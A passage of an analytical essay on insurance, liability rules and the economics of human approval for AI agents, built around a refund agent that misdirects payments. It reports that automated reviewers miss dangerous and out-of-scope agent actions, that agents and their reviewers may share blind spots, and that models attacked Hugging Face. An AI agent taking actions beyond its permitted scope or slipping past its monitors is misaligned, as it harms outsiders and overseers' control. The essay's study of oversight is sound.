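The retailer's own $40,000 loss is harder to insure because no outsider is claiming it. Munich Re's aiSure, which dates from 2018, can cover such losses indirectly. Suppose the vendor guarantees that 99.9% of refunds will reach the right account and promises compensation if they don't. If the agent falls below that rate, the vendor pays the retailer and Munich Re reimburses the vendor. The retailer doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but it is protected only if the vendor offers such a guarantee.

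AIUC combines insurance with its own safety standard, AIUC-1. Trout and colleagues describe the standard as covering the security, safety and reliability of agents in businesses. To obtain certification, a firm must pass an audit and reach set scores in technical tests, which it repeats every quarter. One control, for example, deals with hallucinations and calls for filters that check whether an answer has a source. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly, which makes it more current than a broad management standard such as ISO 42001 but harder for a firm to keep up with. (That ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection with the insurance forms.)

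AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard and sells the insurance that relies on it. If AIUC or its insurers pay the claims, they have a reason to make the tests demanding, but they also want customers, and strict tests discourage customers. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest in their comparison of standards. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the model or the cloud servers, so a certificate doesn't cover everything the agent depends on.

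### Advertised cover and paid claims

In the broadest survey of the market, Leung and colleagues listed 55 threats, from hallucinations to stolen models, and compared each with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions as of May 2026. Three people coded each of the 1,430 combinations, and language models helped find and check sources.

| Public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
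|---|---|---|
| Affirmatively covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found, or not relevant | 969 | – |

The 52.7% is not the chance that a policy will cover an agent's loss. Fourteen of the 26 entries are products sold specifically for AI, so affirmative cover should be common among them. Leung and colleagues also relied largely on marketing material, and counted a threat as covered if a product page named it. They call the affirmative count an upper bound because the actual policy wording may be narrower.

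The counts are more useful for comparing products. By this measure, AIUC's policy covers 44 of the 55 threats, Armilla's 30, Testudo's 22 and Munich Re's aiSure 12. Berkley's exclusion for D&O and similar policies removes 39. The ISO exclusions remove just three, because the coders counted only threats that the wording directly captures. Leung and colleagues expect these exclusions to apply more widely in practice.

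Insurers don't necessarily offer the most cover where incidents are most common. In a companion paper, Leung and three colleagues matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a model gets worse as conditions change, but none of the incidents involved it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift is gradual and may never make the news, so it may still cause losses that don't appear in public incident data. Still, the mismatch suggests insurers began with risks they could measure.

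There is very little evidence on whether these policies pay. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the affirmative products. Armilla and AIUC had sold liability cover for less than two policy years, and Munich Re doesn't publish separate loss figures for aiSure. A retailer choosing a policy can compare promises and limits, but not how often each insurer has rejected a claim like its own.

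### Setting a price without a loss history

Car insurers can study millions of past accidents. Insurers of agents have few claims to study, and an agent may behave differently after its next update. Trout and colleagues propose starting from this calculation:

**premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Severity is the cost of one incident, and exposure is how much the firm uses the agent. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and the industry. The shared-risk factor adds a charge in case many customers claim at once.

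Suppose tests suggest that the refund agent will make one serious payment error in every 200,000 refunds, at a cost of $40,000 each time. A retailer that sends 100,000 refunds a year can expect to lose $20,000 a year. The insurer takes off 20% because the retailer's software compares account numbers, then adds 25% for shared risk, which brings the figure back to $20,000. With a profit margin of 20%, the premium is $25,000. (A real insurer would also add its running costs.)

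The probability is the hardest number to find. Trout and colleagues propose estimating it by running the agent on realistic tasks, and estimating the worst possible loss through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the agent fail. Unlike claims data, which come from older systems, these tests measure the current one. They would also let an insurer charge a careful firm less than a careless one that uses the same model.

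But the price can depend heavily on which test the insurer uses. Claude Code's automated reviewer missed 11% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment and 54% of the out-of-scope actions in the test by Yang and colleagues. If an insurer used the 11% figure for a firm whose agents mostly make out-of-scope mistakes, it would charge about a fifth of what it should. Firms know more about their own work than insurers do, so the firms whose risk the tests understate would be the most eager to buy.

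AIUC analysed public data and found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. They also think that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive, and one very large claim can cost an insurer more than thousands of small ones.

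### What underwriters ask about approval and logs

An underwriter decides whether to insure a firm and on what terms. Trout and colleagues suggest that underwriters ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how much human oversight there is, and which systems the agent can reach. They also suggest asking who manages the risk, how the firm tests and reverses changes, and whether it logs incidents and near misses. These questions are partly a proposal, since insurers are only starting to consider a company's AI practices, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*.

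An underwriter who asks "Does a person approve payments?" and gets a yes would still know little about how carefully that person reads them. Trout and colleagues would ideally look at how often reviewers override the agent, but the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be more informative.

Trout and colleagues mention the "rule of two" for permissions, which says that an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing material from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making significant changes. The refund agent has all three because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and sends money. The retailer could hardly remove one without making the agent useless, so an underwriter would probably ask for payment limits or human approval instead.

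A firm's answers to its insurer can also matter after a loss. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy because the customer, International Control Services, had allegedly misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm takes a similar risk if it tells its insurer that a clerk approves every payment when no clerk does. If it removes the clerk halfway through the year, the effect on its coverage depends on whether the policy requires it to report the change or keep the clerk.

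Logs help a firm prove its claim. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) argues that a firm has to establish that the agent had enforceable limits, that surviving records show what it did and why, and that the loss matches a policy the firm holds. If any of these is missing, the firm may have to bear the loss.

Poor records can hurt the insurer too. The policyholder normally has to prove that a loss is within the policy, while the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies. Suppose the retailer's policy covers agent errors but excludes faults in the underlying model. If no log shows whether the model or the vendor's software scrambled the digits, the insurer may be unable to rely on the exclusion. Trout and colleagues suggest testing this by running the same prompts through the model without the vendor's software, but that takes expert time and would hardly be worthwhile for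 a $40,000 claim.

Some companies want to check agents continuously instead of once a year. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading. Harbor just raised $10 million* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that plans to combine an automated reviewer with insurance. Harbor would monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and pay for some of the losses from those it missed. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex don't come with a promise to pay for such losses.

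### One faulty model and many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million through an AI agent. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500, so the insurer can set a premium with some confidence.

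Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and the only danger is a fault in it that appears once a century on average and hits every firm. The average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in the year the fault appears. If the insurer collected $10 million a year and the fault appeared in the third year, it would have at most $30 million in premiums to cover the $1 billion.

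Real agents fall somewhere between these cases. Trout and colleagues report that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply the models for over 80% of business deployments. One update can therefore change many agents on the same day. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable and withdrew the update about a week later, after users complained that the model flattered them. That change caused no large insured loss, but an update that made agents worse at copying account numbers would have spread in the same way.

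Several things limit the damage from a fault that many agents share. Developers often keep a second company's model as a backup, each supplier offers several models, and vendors can fix a fault quickly. Firms also use agents for different jobs, so a fault that disrupts payments may not affect a coding agent. But many agents also share cloud providers and tools, which can have faults too, and a single court ruling could make thousands of deployers liable for a kind of loss they weren't liable for before.

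Insurers mostly keep limits low and exclude failures by the companies that supply models. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers such losses across all of an insurer's customers. So a retailer that buys affirmative AI cover because it fears the model will fail may find that the policy pays only if the fault was in the vendor's software or the retailer's settings.

A similar problem arises within one firm, because a single error can produce hundreds of payments. With a policy that covered its own losses above a retention of $10,000 per loss, the retailer would recover $30,000 if the weekend's $40,000 counted as one loss, but nothing if it counted as 300 losses of about $133 each. For large claims, treating many losses as one can instead reduce the payout, because the policy's limit may apply only once. After the September 11 attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction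 of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues therefore want AI policies to specify what links related errors, such as a shared faulty dataset.

Covering failures across many firms would take far more money than current policies offer. Leung and colleagues expect simpler arrangements first, such as indemnities from model suppliers and backup models, followed by funds that similar firms own together. Pools run by reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), bonds that pass the risk to investors, and a government guarantee would come later. Each has a practical obstacle. For example, investors would need an agreed measure of when a model has failed, and the size of a supplier's outage may not match its customers' losses. For now, a retailer that fears a faulty update would do better to arrange a second model and a way to stop payments quickly.

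## How liability and insurance change the decision to remove approval

Whether human approval saves a firm money depends partly on what share of an expected loss the firm itself would pay. Court rulings, contracts and insurance policies all change that share. But many firms that remove human approval now replace it with an automated reviewer, which leaves fewer errors for a person to catch. Higher liability therefore gives these firms less reason to restore human approval than it would if they had no automated reviewer.

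### What moves the borne share

Suppose an agent's mistake costs $50,000 in total. The firm that deployed the agent loses $10,000, and outsiders lose $40,000.

| What happens to the outsiders' $40,000 | The firm pays | Borne share |
|---|---|---|
| They recover nothing, for instance because it is pure economic loss | $10,000 | 20% |
| They win full damages half the time | $30,000 on average | 60% |
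| They always win full damages | $50,000 | 100% |
| They always win, but the firm has only $25,000 in assets | $25,000 | 50% |
| They always win, but their contracts with the firm cap their claims at $6,000 in total | $16,000 | 32% |
| They always win, and a liability insurer pays all but the first $5,000 | $15,000 | 30% |

In the last row, the premium is a fixed cost. If the insurer instead charges more to firms that drop approval, those firms bear part of the loss through their premiums.

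By contrast, a cap on the vendor's liability raises the deployer's share, as in the earlier example where the customer bore 97% of a $2 million loss.

### A person behind the automated reviewer

In the earlier worked example, one action in 10,000 caused a $50,000 loss, and a careful person, the firm's only check, prevented $3.00 of expected loss per action at a cost of $0.75. Now suppose the firm already has an automated reviewer that catches 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did with plainly dangerous commands. The expected loss falls from $5 to $0.55 per action. If a careful person catches 60% of the remaining errors, human review prevents another $0.33 per action but still costs $0.75. Even a firm that bears the whole loss would then remove human approval, and society would be better off if it did.

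Human approval still pays when the possible loss is large enough. If m is the automated reviewer's miss rate, the smallest loss that justifies a review is

**L = c ÷ (s × q × m × d)**

where, as before, c is the cost of the review, s the borne share, q the chance that an action is harmful and d the person's catch rate. With these numbers, that is about $114,000 for a firm that bears the whole loss and $568,000 for a firm that bears 20%.

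The answer depends heavily on the automated reviewer. Claude Code's missed 54% of the out-of-scope actions in the test by Yang and colleagues.

| | Reviewer misses 11% | Reviewer misses 54% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss left per action | $0.55 | $2.70 |
| Loss that a careful person then prevents | $0.33 | $1.62 |
| Borne share at which approval pays, for a $50,000 loss | Never pays | 46% |
| Smallest loss worth reviewing at s = 100% | $114,000 | $23,000 |
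| Smallest loss worth reviewing at s = 20% | $568,000 | $116,000 |

With the weaker reviewer, approval immediately pays for itself if the firm bears the whole loss. A firm that bears 20% of the loss saves only $0.32 per review and still drops approval, so in this case the decision depends on how much of the loss the firm bears.

Liability also matters for riskier groups of actions, such as deletions from a live database, where one in 1,000 might be harmful. Without an automated reviewer, careful human approval saves $6 per deletion for the firm that bears 20% of the losses. If an automated reviewer already catches 89% of the harmful deletions, human approval saves the firm only $0.66 per deletion, slightly less than it costs. It would still save society $3.30. Adding a good automated check can therefore lead a firm to drop human approval that is still worth its cost to society.

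For routine work, higher liability is more likely to lead firms to adopt better automated checks, payment limits and alerts than to bring back human approval. Suppose a better check costs an extra $0.10 per action and cuts the miss rate from 11% to 5.5%, which prevents about $0.28 of loss. A firm that bears the whole loss would buy it, but one that bears 20% would save less than $0.06 and keep the old version.

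### When people and software miss the same things

The extended example assumes that the careful person catches 60% of harmful actions whether or not the automated reviewer has already missed them. It also leaves out the cost of refusing harmless actions, but the first assumption is more doubtful.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands but only about 5% (six of 116) of those that auto mode missed. If a careful person's catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would drop from 60% to 23%. The review would then prevent $0.13 instead of $0.33, and the smallest loss worth reviewing would rise to about $300,000, or $1.5 million for a firm that bears 20% of the loss. Six commands are too few for a precise estimate, but a lower catch rate is plausible because a command that looks harmless to software may look harmless to a person too.

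The opposite could happen when limits are unwritten, because the user may know a rule that the reviewer doesn't. If people caught 80% of the actions that the weaker reviewer missed, each review would prevent $2.16 in losses. If they caught only 20%, it would prevent $0.54 and cost more than it saved, even under full liability. Yang and colleagues didn't test people on these actions, so nobody knows which figure is closer.

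The agent and its automated reviewer may also share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues assume. Anthropic's 89% doesn't measure this problem, because the testers and auto mode judged commands that Anthropic had planted, not the agent's own mistakes. If the reviewer tends to accept the agent's misunderstandings, its real miss rate is higher than in the test, and human approval is worth more. A firm that puts the vendor's 89% into the formula could easily drop approval too soon.

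### Care and the amount of work agents do

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard economic model of accident law. A firm spends x on care. An accident would cause harm h, and its probability, p(x), falls as the firm spends more. The level of care that is best for society minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for every accident, so it minimises the same sum. Under negligence, if the court sets the required care at the level that minimises this sum, the firm meets the standard because doing so costs less than paying damages. Both rules then produce the same care. For the routine actions above, the best care is the automated reviewer alone, so neither rule would restore human approval.

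Negligence and strict liability differ in how much they discourage the activity itself. Suppose the remaining $0.55 of expected harm per action falls entirely on outsiders, and each action is worth $0.30 to the firm. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it lets the agent act. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay $0.55 for a $0.30 benefit, so it would not let the agent act. Over a million such actions, a firm liable only for negligence gains $300,000 while outsiders lose $550,000.

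This distinction between care and activity levels matters for agents because an extra action costs little to run. A retailer that would never pay a clerk to contact every past customer about a possible refund might let an agent do it. Strict liability would make the retailer take the cost of mistaken payments into account. But Shavell (2018) notes that strict liability can do little to reduce risk if an activity is safe once people take proper care, which is probably true of much of the coding that agents do in a sandbox.

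Full liability could also discourage useful work. Herbosch argues that agents sometimes create benefits that neither their developers nor their deployers can charge for, as when a medical agent's mistakes help improve care for later patients. A firm that had to pay for all the harm but kept only part of the benefit would use the agent too little. Herbosch suggests that society could bear part of the cost through insurance schemes or subsidies. The argument is much weaker for the furniture retailer, which keeps most of the savings from replacing its clerk.

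### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for the person or firm that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The idea comes largely from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Making the least-cost avoider bear the loss gives it a reason to prevent the accident.

In the refund example, the caterer could not have avoided receiving the wrong payment. The retailer could have paid a clerk perhaps $400 to work that weekend. The vendor could have added software that compares the account number on each payment with the one the customer typed. If this cost $20,000 to build and the vendor had 1,000 customers, the one-time cost would be $20 per customer. The vendor is therefore the least-cost avoider, but its contract makes it bear only a small part of any large loss.

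Retailers could negotiate for the approval check and pay $20 more for the agent. A retailer would do this to protect its own money, but it has no reason to do it for strangers it doesn't have to compensate.

Shavell notes that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that one party can prevent the accident alone. With AI agents, prevention often depends on both the vendor and the retailer. The vendor can compare account numbers, but only the retailer can decide who is on duty when an alert arrives. Liability rules that consider both parties' carelessness can in theory lead both to take proper care, though courts would need to know what care each should have taken.

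Alan Sykes's *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) analyses the case where an employee causes more harm than they can pay for. Holding the employer liable for that harm, known as vicarious liability, gives a party with more money a reason to select and supervise its staff carefully. An AI agent has no money, so this reasoning suggests that a firm should be liable for its agent's mistakes at least as fully as for an employee's.

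Under the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reading of English law, a firm can be vicariously liable for an employee but not for software. This difference could reward a firm for removing the human approver. Suppose there is no automated reviewer and each payment carries an expected loss of $5, all borne by outsiders. A careful clerk would reduce that loss to $2 and cost $0.75 per payment. Suppose also that victims recover 80% of their losses if a clerk approved the payment, because they can base a claim on the employee's carelessness, but only 30% if the agent acted alone.

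| | With the clerk | Without the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to outsiders before compensation | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| Compensation the retailer pays | $1.60 | $1.50 |
| Cost of the clerk | $0.75 | $0 |
| Total cost to the retailer | $2.35 | $1.50 |

The retailer would remove the clerk, although the clerk prevents $3.00 of harm for $0.75. If victims recovered 30% in both cases, the retailer would keep the clerk, because its total cost would be $1.35 with the clerk and $1.50 without. The recovery rates are invented, but the example shows how a rule meant to protect victims can leave them worse off if it applies only to people.

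### Firms too poor to pay

A court can order a firm to pay more money than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person has the same reason to be careful as someone who might cause $30,000 of harm.

Suppose a start-up with $50,000 in assets lets an agent take actions that could each cause a $1 million loss, with the same one-in-10,000 odds and the automated reviewer that catches 89% of harmful actions. Adding human review would prevent $6.60 of expected harm per action and cost $0.75, so a careful person would pay for it. But the start-up can lose only $50,000, so the review saves it only $0.33. Under strict liability, a firm with less than $114,000 would never find this review worthwhile, no matter how much harm the action could do.

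Negligence can give a firm that is short of money but not destitute a stronger reason to keep human review than strict liability does. Consider a firm with $100,000 facing the same $1 million risk. Without a human reviewer, it expects to pay $1.10 per action. Under strict liability, a careful reviewer cuts this by 60%, saving $0.66, which is less than the $0.75 the review costs. Under negligence, if the court requires careful review, a firm that provides it owes nothing, so the review saves the full $1.10 and is worth paying for. With these numbers, careful review is worth its cost to a firm with at least about $68,000 in assets under negligence, but only from about $114,000 under strict liability.

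This advantage depends on whether a court can distinguish careful review from merely clicking "approve". Shavell notes that courts can't include in the standard of care any precautions they can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. An approver's attention is just as hard to observe.

### When a click counts as care

Suppose a court or regulator treats any human approval as enough to avoid liability. If an action has $0.55 of expected harm left after automated review, a firm with no human approver would be liable for all of it. A five-second click costs about $0.13 and removes that liability, while a careful review costs $0.75 and gives the same legal protection. The firm will choose the click, which prevents at most $0.07 of harm if the person catches 13.6% of what the software missed. The click costs more than the harm it prevents, and victims lose their compensation.

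*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer required by the EU's rules on human oversight could become a "liability sponge", which is much the same as a moral crumple zone. A firm might also use the overseer's presence to justify weaker technical safeguards. Legal incentives are part of the cause, since a firm has more reason to appoint a nominal approver if doing so reduces its liability.

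A court can reduce this incentive by asking about the conditions in which the person worked. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that, in some cases where a person and an AI system work closely together, fault should depend on whether the person had what they needed to exercise meaningful judgment. In the refund example, a court would ask whether the clerk saw the account number the customer typed, how many payments were waiting, and whether refusing one got the clerk in trouble with a manager. The approval would do little to help the firm's defense if the firm gave the clerk two seconds per payment.

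*Acting with AI* recognises that this approach is limited by its need for good evidence about each interaction. Where such evidence is unavailable, the paper favours strict liability for compensating victims. Strict liability also removes the legal value of approving an action without reviewing it, because the firm pays whether or not anybody approved the action.

### Logs can help or hurt the firm

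The detailed logs that help a firm defend itself or claim on its insurance can also show that it knew about a danger and ignored it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that an AI system's own risk assessments could give courts the probabilities and loss estimates they need for Learned Hand's test. If an automated reviewer recorded a 5% chance that a command would destroy customer data worth $100,000, the claimant could point to a $5,000 expected loss that a $0.75 review might have prevented.

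Firms have responded badly to a similar problem in cybersecurity. Drawing on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers handling a breach often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who in the company could see the findings, and increasingly asked for no final report. They also often refused to give insurers written accounts of the breach. The lawyers wanted to keep damaging documents away from people who might sue, but this made it harder for the firm and its insurer to prevent the next breach.

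Their fear has some basis. JD Supra reports that US courts have increasingly ordered firms to hand over investigators' reports that seemed to serve a business purpose. A report with many technical findings and recommendations is more likely to look like a business document, so the most useful reports may be the hardest to keep confidential.

With agents, the same fear could discourage a firm from measuring how well its approvers work. If the retailer plants fake refunds and finds that its clerk misses 86% of them, it can improve the process. But if it does nothing, a claimant could use the test result against it, so under a negligence rule, not testing may look safer. Strict liability reduces that temptation because the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness.

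The comparison with cybersecurity is limited because Schwarcz and colleagues studied investigations after a breach, whereas agents produce logs during ordinary work, which are harder to keep from a court. A firm that deletes its logs may also lose an insurance claim or a dispute with its vendor. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting investigators' work from use in lawsuits while requiring firms to disclose specific technical evidence. For agents, this could mean giving a claimant the session log while letting the firm discuss improvements in private.

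### Can insurers make firms careful?

Insurance can make a firm less careful because the insurer pays for accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. But the insurer wants fewer claims, and it can refuse to cover careless firms or charge them more.

For the action that could cause a $1 million loss, an insurer expects to pay $11 per action if only the 89% automated reviewer checks it, or $4.40 if a careful person also does. If the premium reflects that difference, the person's review costs the firm $0.75 and saves it $6.60. Even the start-up with $50,000 has this incentive, because it pays for the expected loss in advance through the premium. If the premium is the same either way, the review reduces only the losses the firm bears itself, which saves about $0.07 per action with a $10,000 retention.

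Shavell expects insurance to preserve the incentive to take care where an insurer can cheaply verify a precaution, such as the installation of a safety device, and to weaken it where the insurer can't monitor behaviour. A sandbox, a payment limit or an alert resembles a safety device, whereas a reviewer's attention is behaviour that an insurer would struggle to monitor. Insurers are therefore likely to push firms towards technical checks, and may speed up the removal of human approval where those checks look adequate.

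The history of cyber insurance is discouraging. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes a 2012 meeting at which the US Department of Homeland Security discussed how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would identify the best security practices and give discounts to firms that adopted them. Instead, most insurers based their prices on a customer's revenue and industry. They asked customers many questions about their security measures but seldom checked how well those measures worked. A firm could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and still have old accounts where it had forgotten to turn it on. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware claims surprised insurers and led them to raise prices sharply.

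Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to follow the same pattern, partly because testing each customer's systems costs money. But Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer may be able to demand a simple control even if it can't price the difference between a good security team and a poor one.

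Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed too. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews many examples. (AIUC, Trout's employer, did not fund the research.)

| Insurance | Evidence that insurers reduced harm | Evidence that they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Motor | Drivers who accepted monitoring in return for possible discounts became 30% safer | One study found strong evidence that buying insurance made drivers less careful |
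| Employment | – | Insurers mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits |
| Directors and officers | – | Insurers often did little to prevent misconduct |
| Environmental | An insurance requirement improved outcomes in oil and gas drilling | Insurers struggle with harm that appears decades later |

Motor insurance is the most encouraging example for agents, because software can record every action just as a monitoring device records a car's speed. An insurer could require access to the agent's logs, plant test errors and adjust the premium when the share of errors caught changes. But the insurer would have to pay for these checks. Trout finds that insurers make much more effort with large commercial customers than with small businesses, so the furniture retailer will probably get only a questionnaire.

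Trout also argues that insurers can do more to reduce large accidents that hurt outsiders than to reduce ordinary product failures. A vendor whose agent regularly fails its customers will lose business even without an insurer's involvement. The caterer was never a customer, so it can't punish the retailer by shopping elsewhere. Clear and fairly strict liability would help, because insurers would then gain more from preventing accidents than from winning legal arguments about them. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, an AIUC employee likewise leaves open whether the new market will spread good practice or turn into box-ticking.

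### Mandatory insurance, strict liability and required approval

A government that wanted firms to keep human approval where it is worthwhile could make them buy insurance, make them pay for harm their agents cause regardless of fault, or require approval for the most dangerous actions.

| Policy | How it changes the decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | Makes a firm with few assets pay for expected losses in advance | Weakens care if premiums ignore it |
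| Strict liability | Raises the borne share without requiring proof of carelessness | Can't collect more than the firm and its insurer have |
| Approval above a stated loss | Applies whatever share of the loss the firm bears | A careless click may satisfy the rule |

Mandatory insurance is mainly a remedy for firms that couldn't pay a large judgment and so have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a buyer with $30,000 considers a $100,000 policy, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses the buyer would never have borne. The economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling in Texas found that an insurance requirement improved small firms' environmental records and moved much of their production to larger companies.

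Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and weakens care when they can't. A minimum asset requirement doesn't rely on an insurer, but either requirement could exclude a small firm whose agent is worth using.

Insurance also depends on liability, as the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out. If the caterer has no legal claim, a compulsory liability policy pays the caterer nothing, and the insurer has no reason to care about misdirected payments. Trout favours a narrow requirement for a few major AI developers, limited to catastrophic risks, over a broad one that many firms could satisfy with a cheap policy. A developer couldn't meet the narrow requirement simply by insuring itself through a company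 it owns. Such a requirement might have given an outsider a say in how OpenAI tested the models that attacked Hugging Face, but it would not affect the retailer.

**Strict liability** would help the caterer more if it covered pure economic loss. It would raise the retailer's share of outsiders' losses and make an empty approval useless as a defence. The share would stay below 100% because some victims would still not bother to claim. Herbosch opposes strict liability for deployers because it doesn't adjust to what they know about the agent. A retailer that has received clear warnings should have to take more care than one whose vendor hid the problem.

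*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls strict liability for deployers an open legal question and warns that it could discourage firms from using agents if they had no practical way to insure against it. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld raises a different objection in an abstract published by LexBlog: many injured people already have health insurance, so making businesses insure the same injuries raises total costs, which customers eventually pay. This objection is serious for physical injuries but matters less for the caterer, who probably has no insurance against a stranger's refund freezing a bank account.

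**Required approval above a stated loss** avoids the cost of reviewing routine work. On the figures above, the threshold would be about $114,000 with a good automated reviewer and $23,000 with a poor one. The law should count the whole loss, including the part that falls on outsiders, so it could make the firm that bears 20% of the loss review actions it would otherwise ignore. But the right threshold rises as the software improves. If the automated reviewer's miss rate fell to 2%, careful approval would be worthwhile only for losses above $625,000.

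Delay could raise the threshold much further. If one approval prompt at 11pm stops a night's work worth $200, the review costs $200.75 and is worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeds about $30 million. *AI Agents Under EU Law* suggests holding only the risky action and any steps that depend on it, while the agent continues with the rest. If 90% of the night's work could continue, the threshold would fall to about $3.1 million. This design could do more to make human approval worth its cost than a moderate increase in liability.

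The rule would also need a test of whether approvers pay attention, such as requiring them to catch a minimum share of planted errors. Otherwise, firms would hire people to approve actions without checking them. Similarly, Schwarcz and Wolff prefer regulation in advance because regulators can require audits, tests and reports of harm without waiting for insurers to work out what is safe.

A threshold for single actions would miss the refund agent's mistakes, which averaged $200. The rule would have to add up related payments. For example, it might require a clerk to compare a sample of account numbers with the customers' forms before the agent sends more than $10,000 in a weekend.
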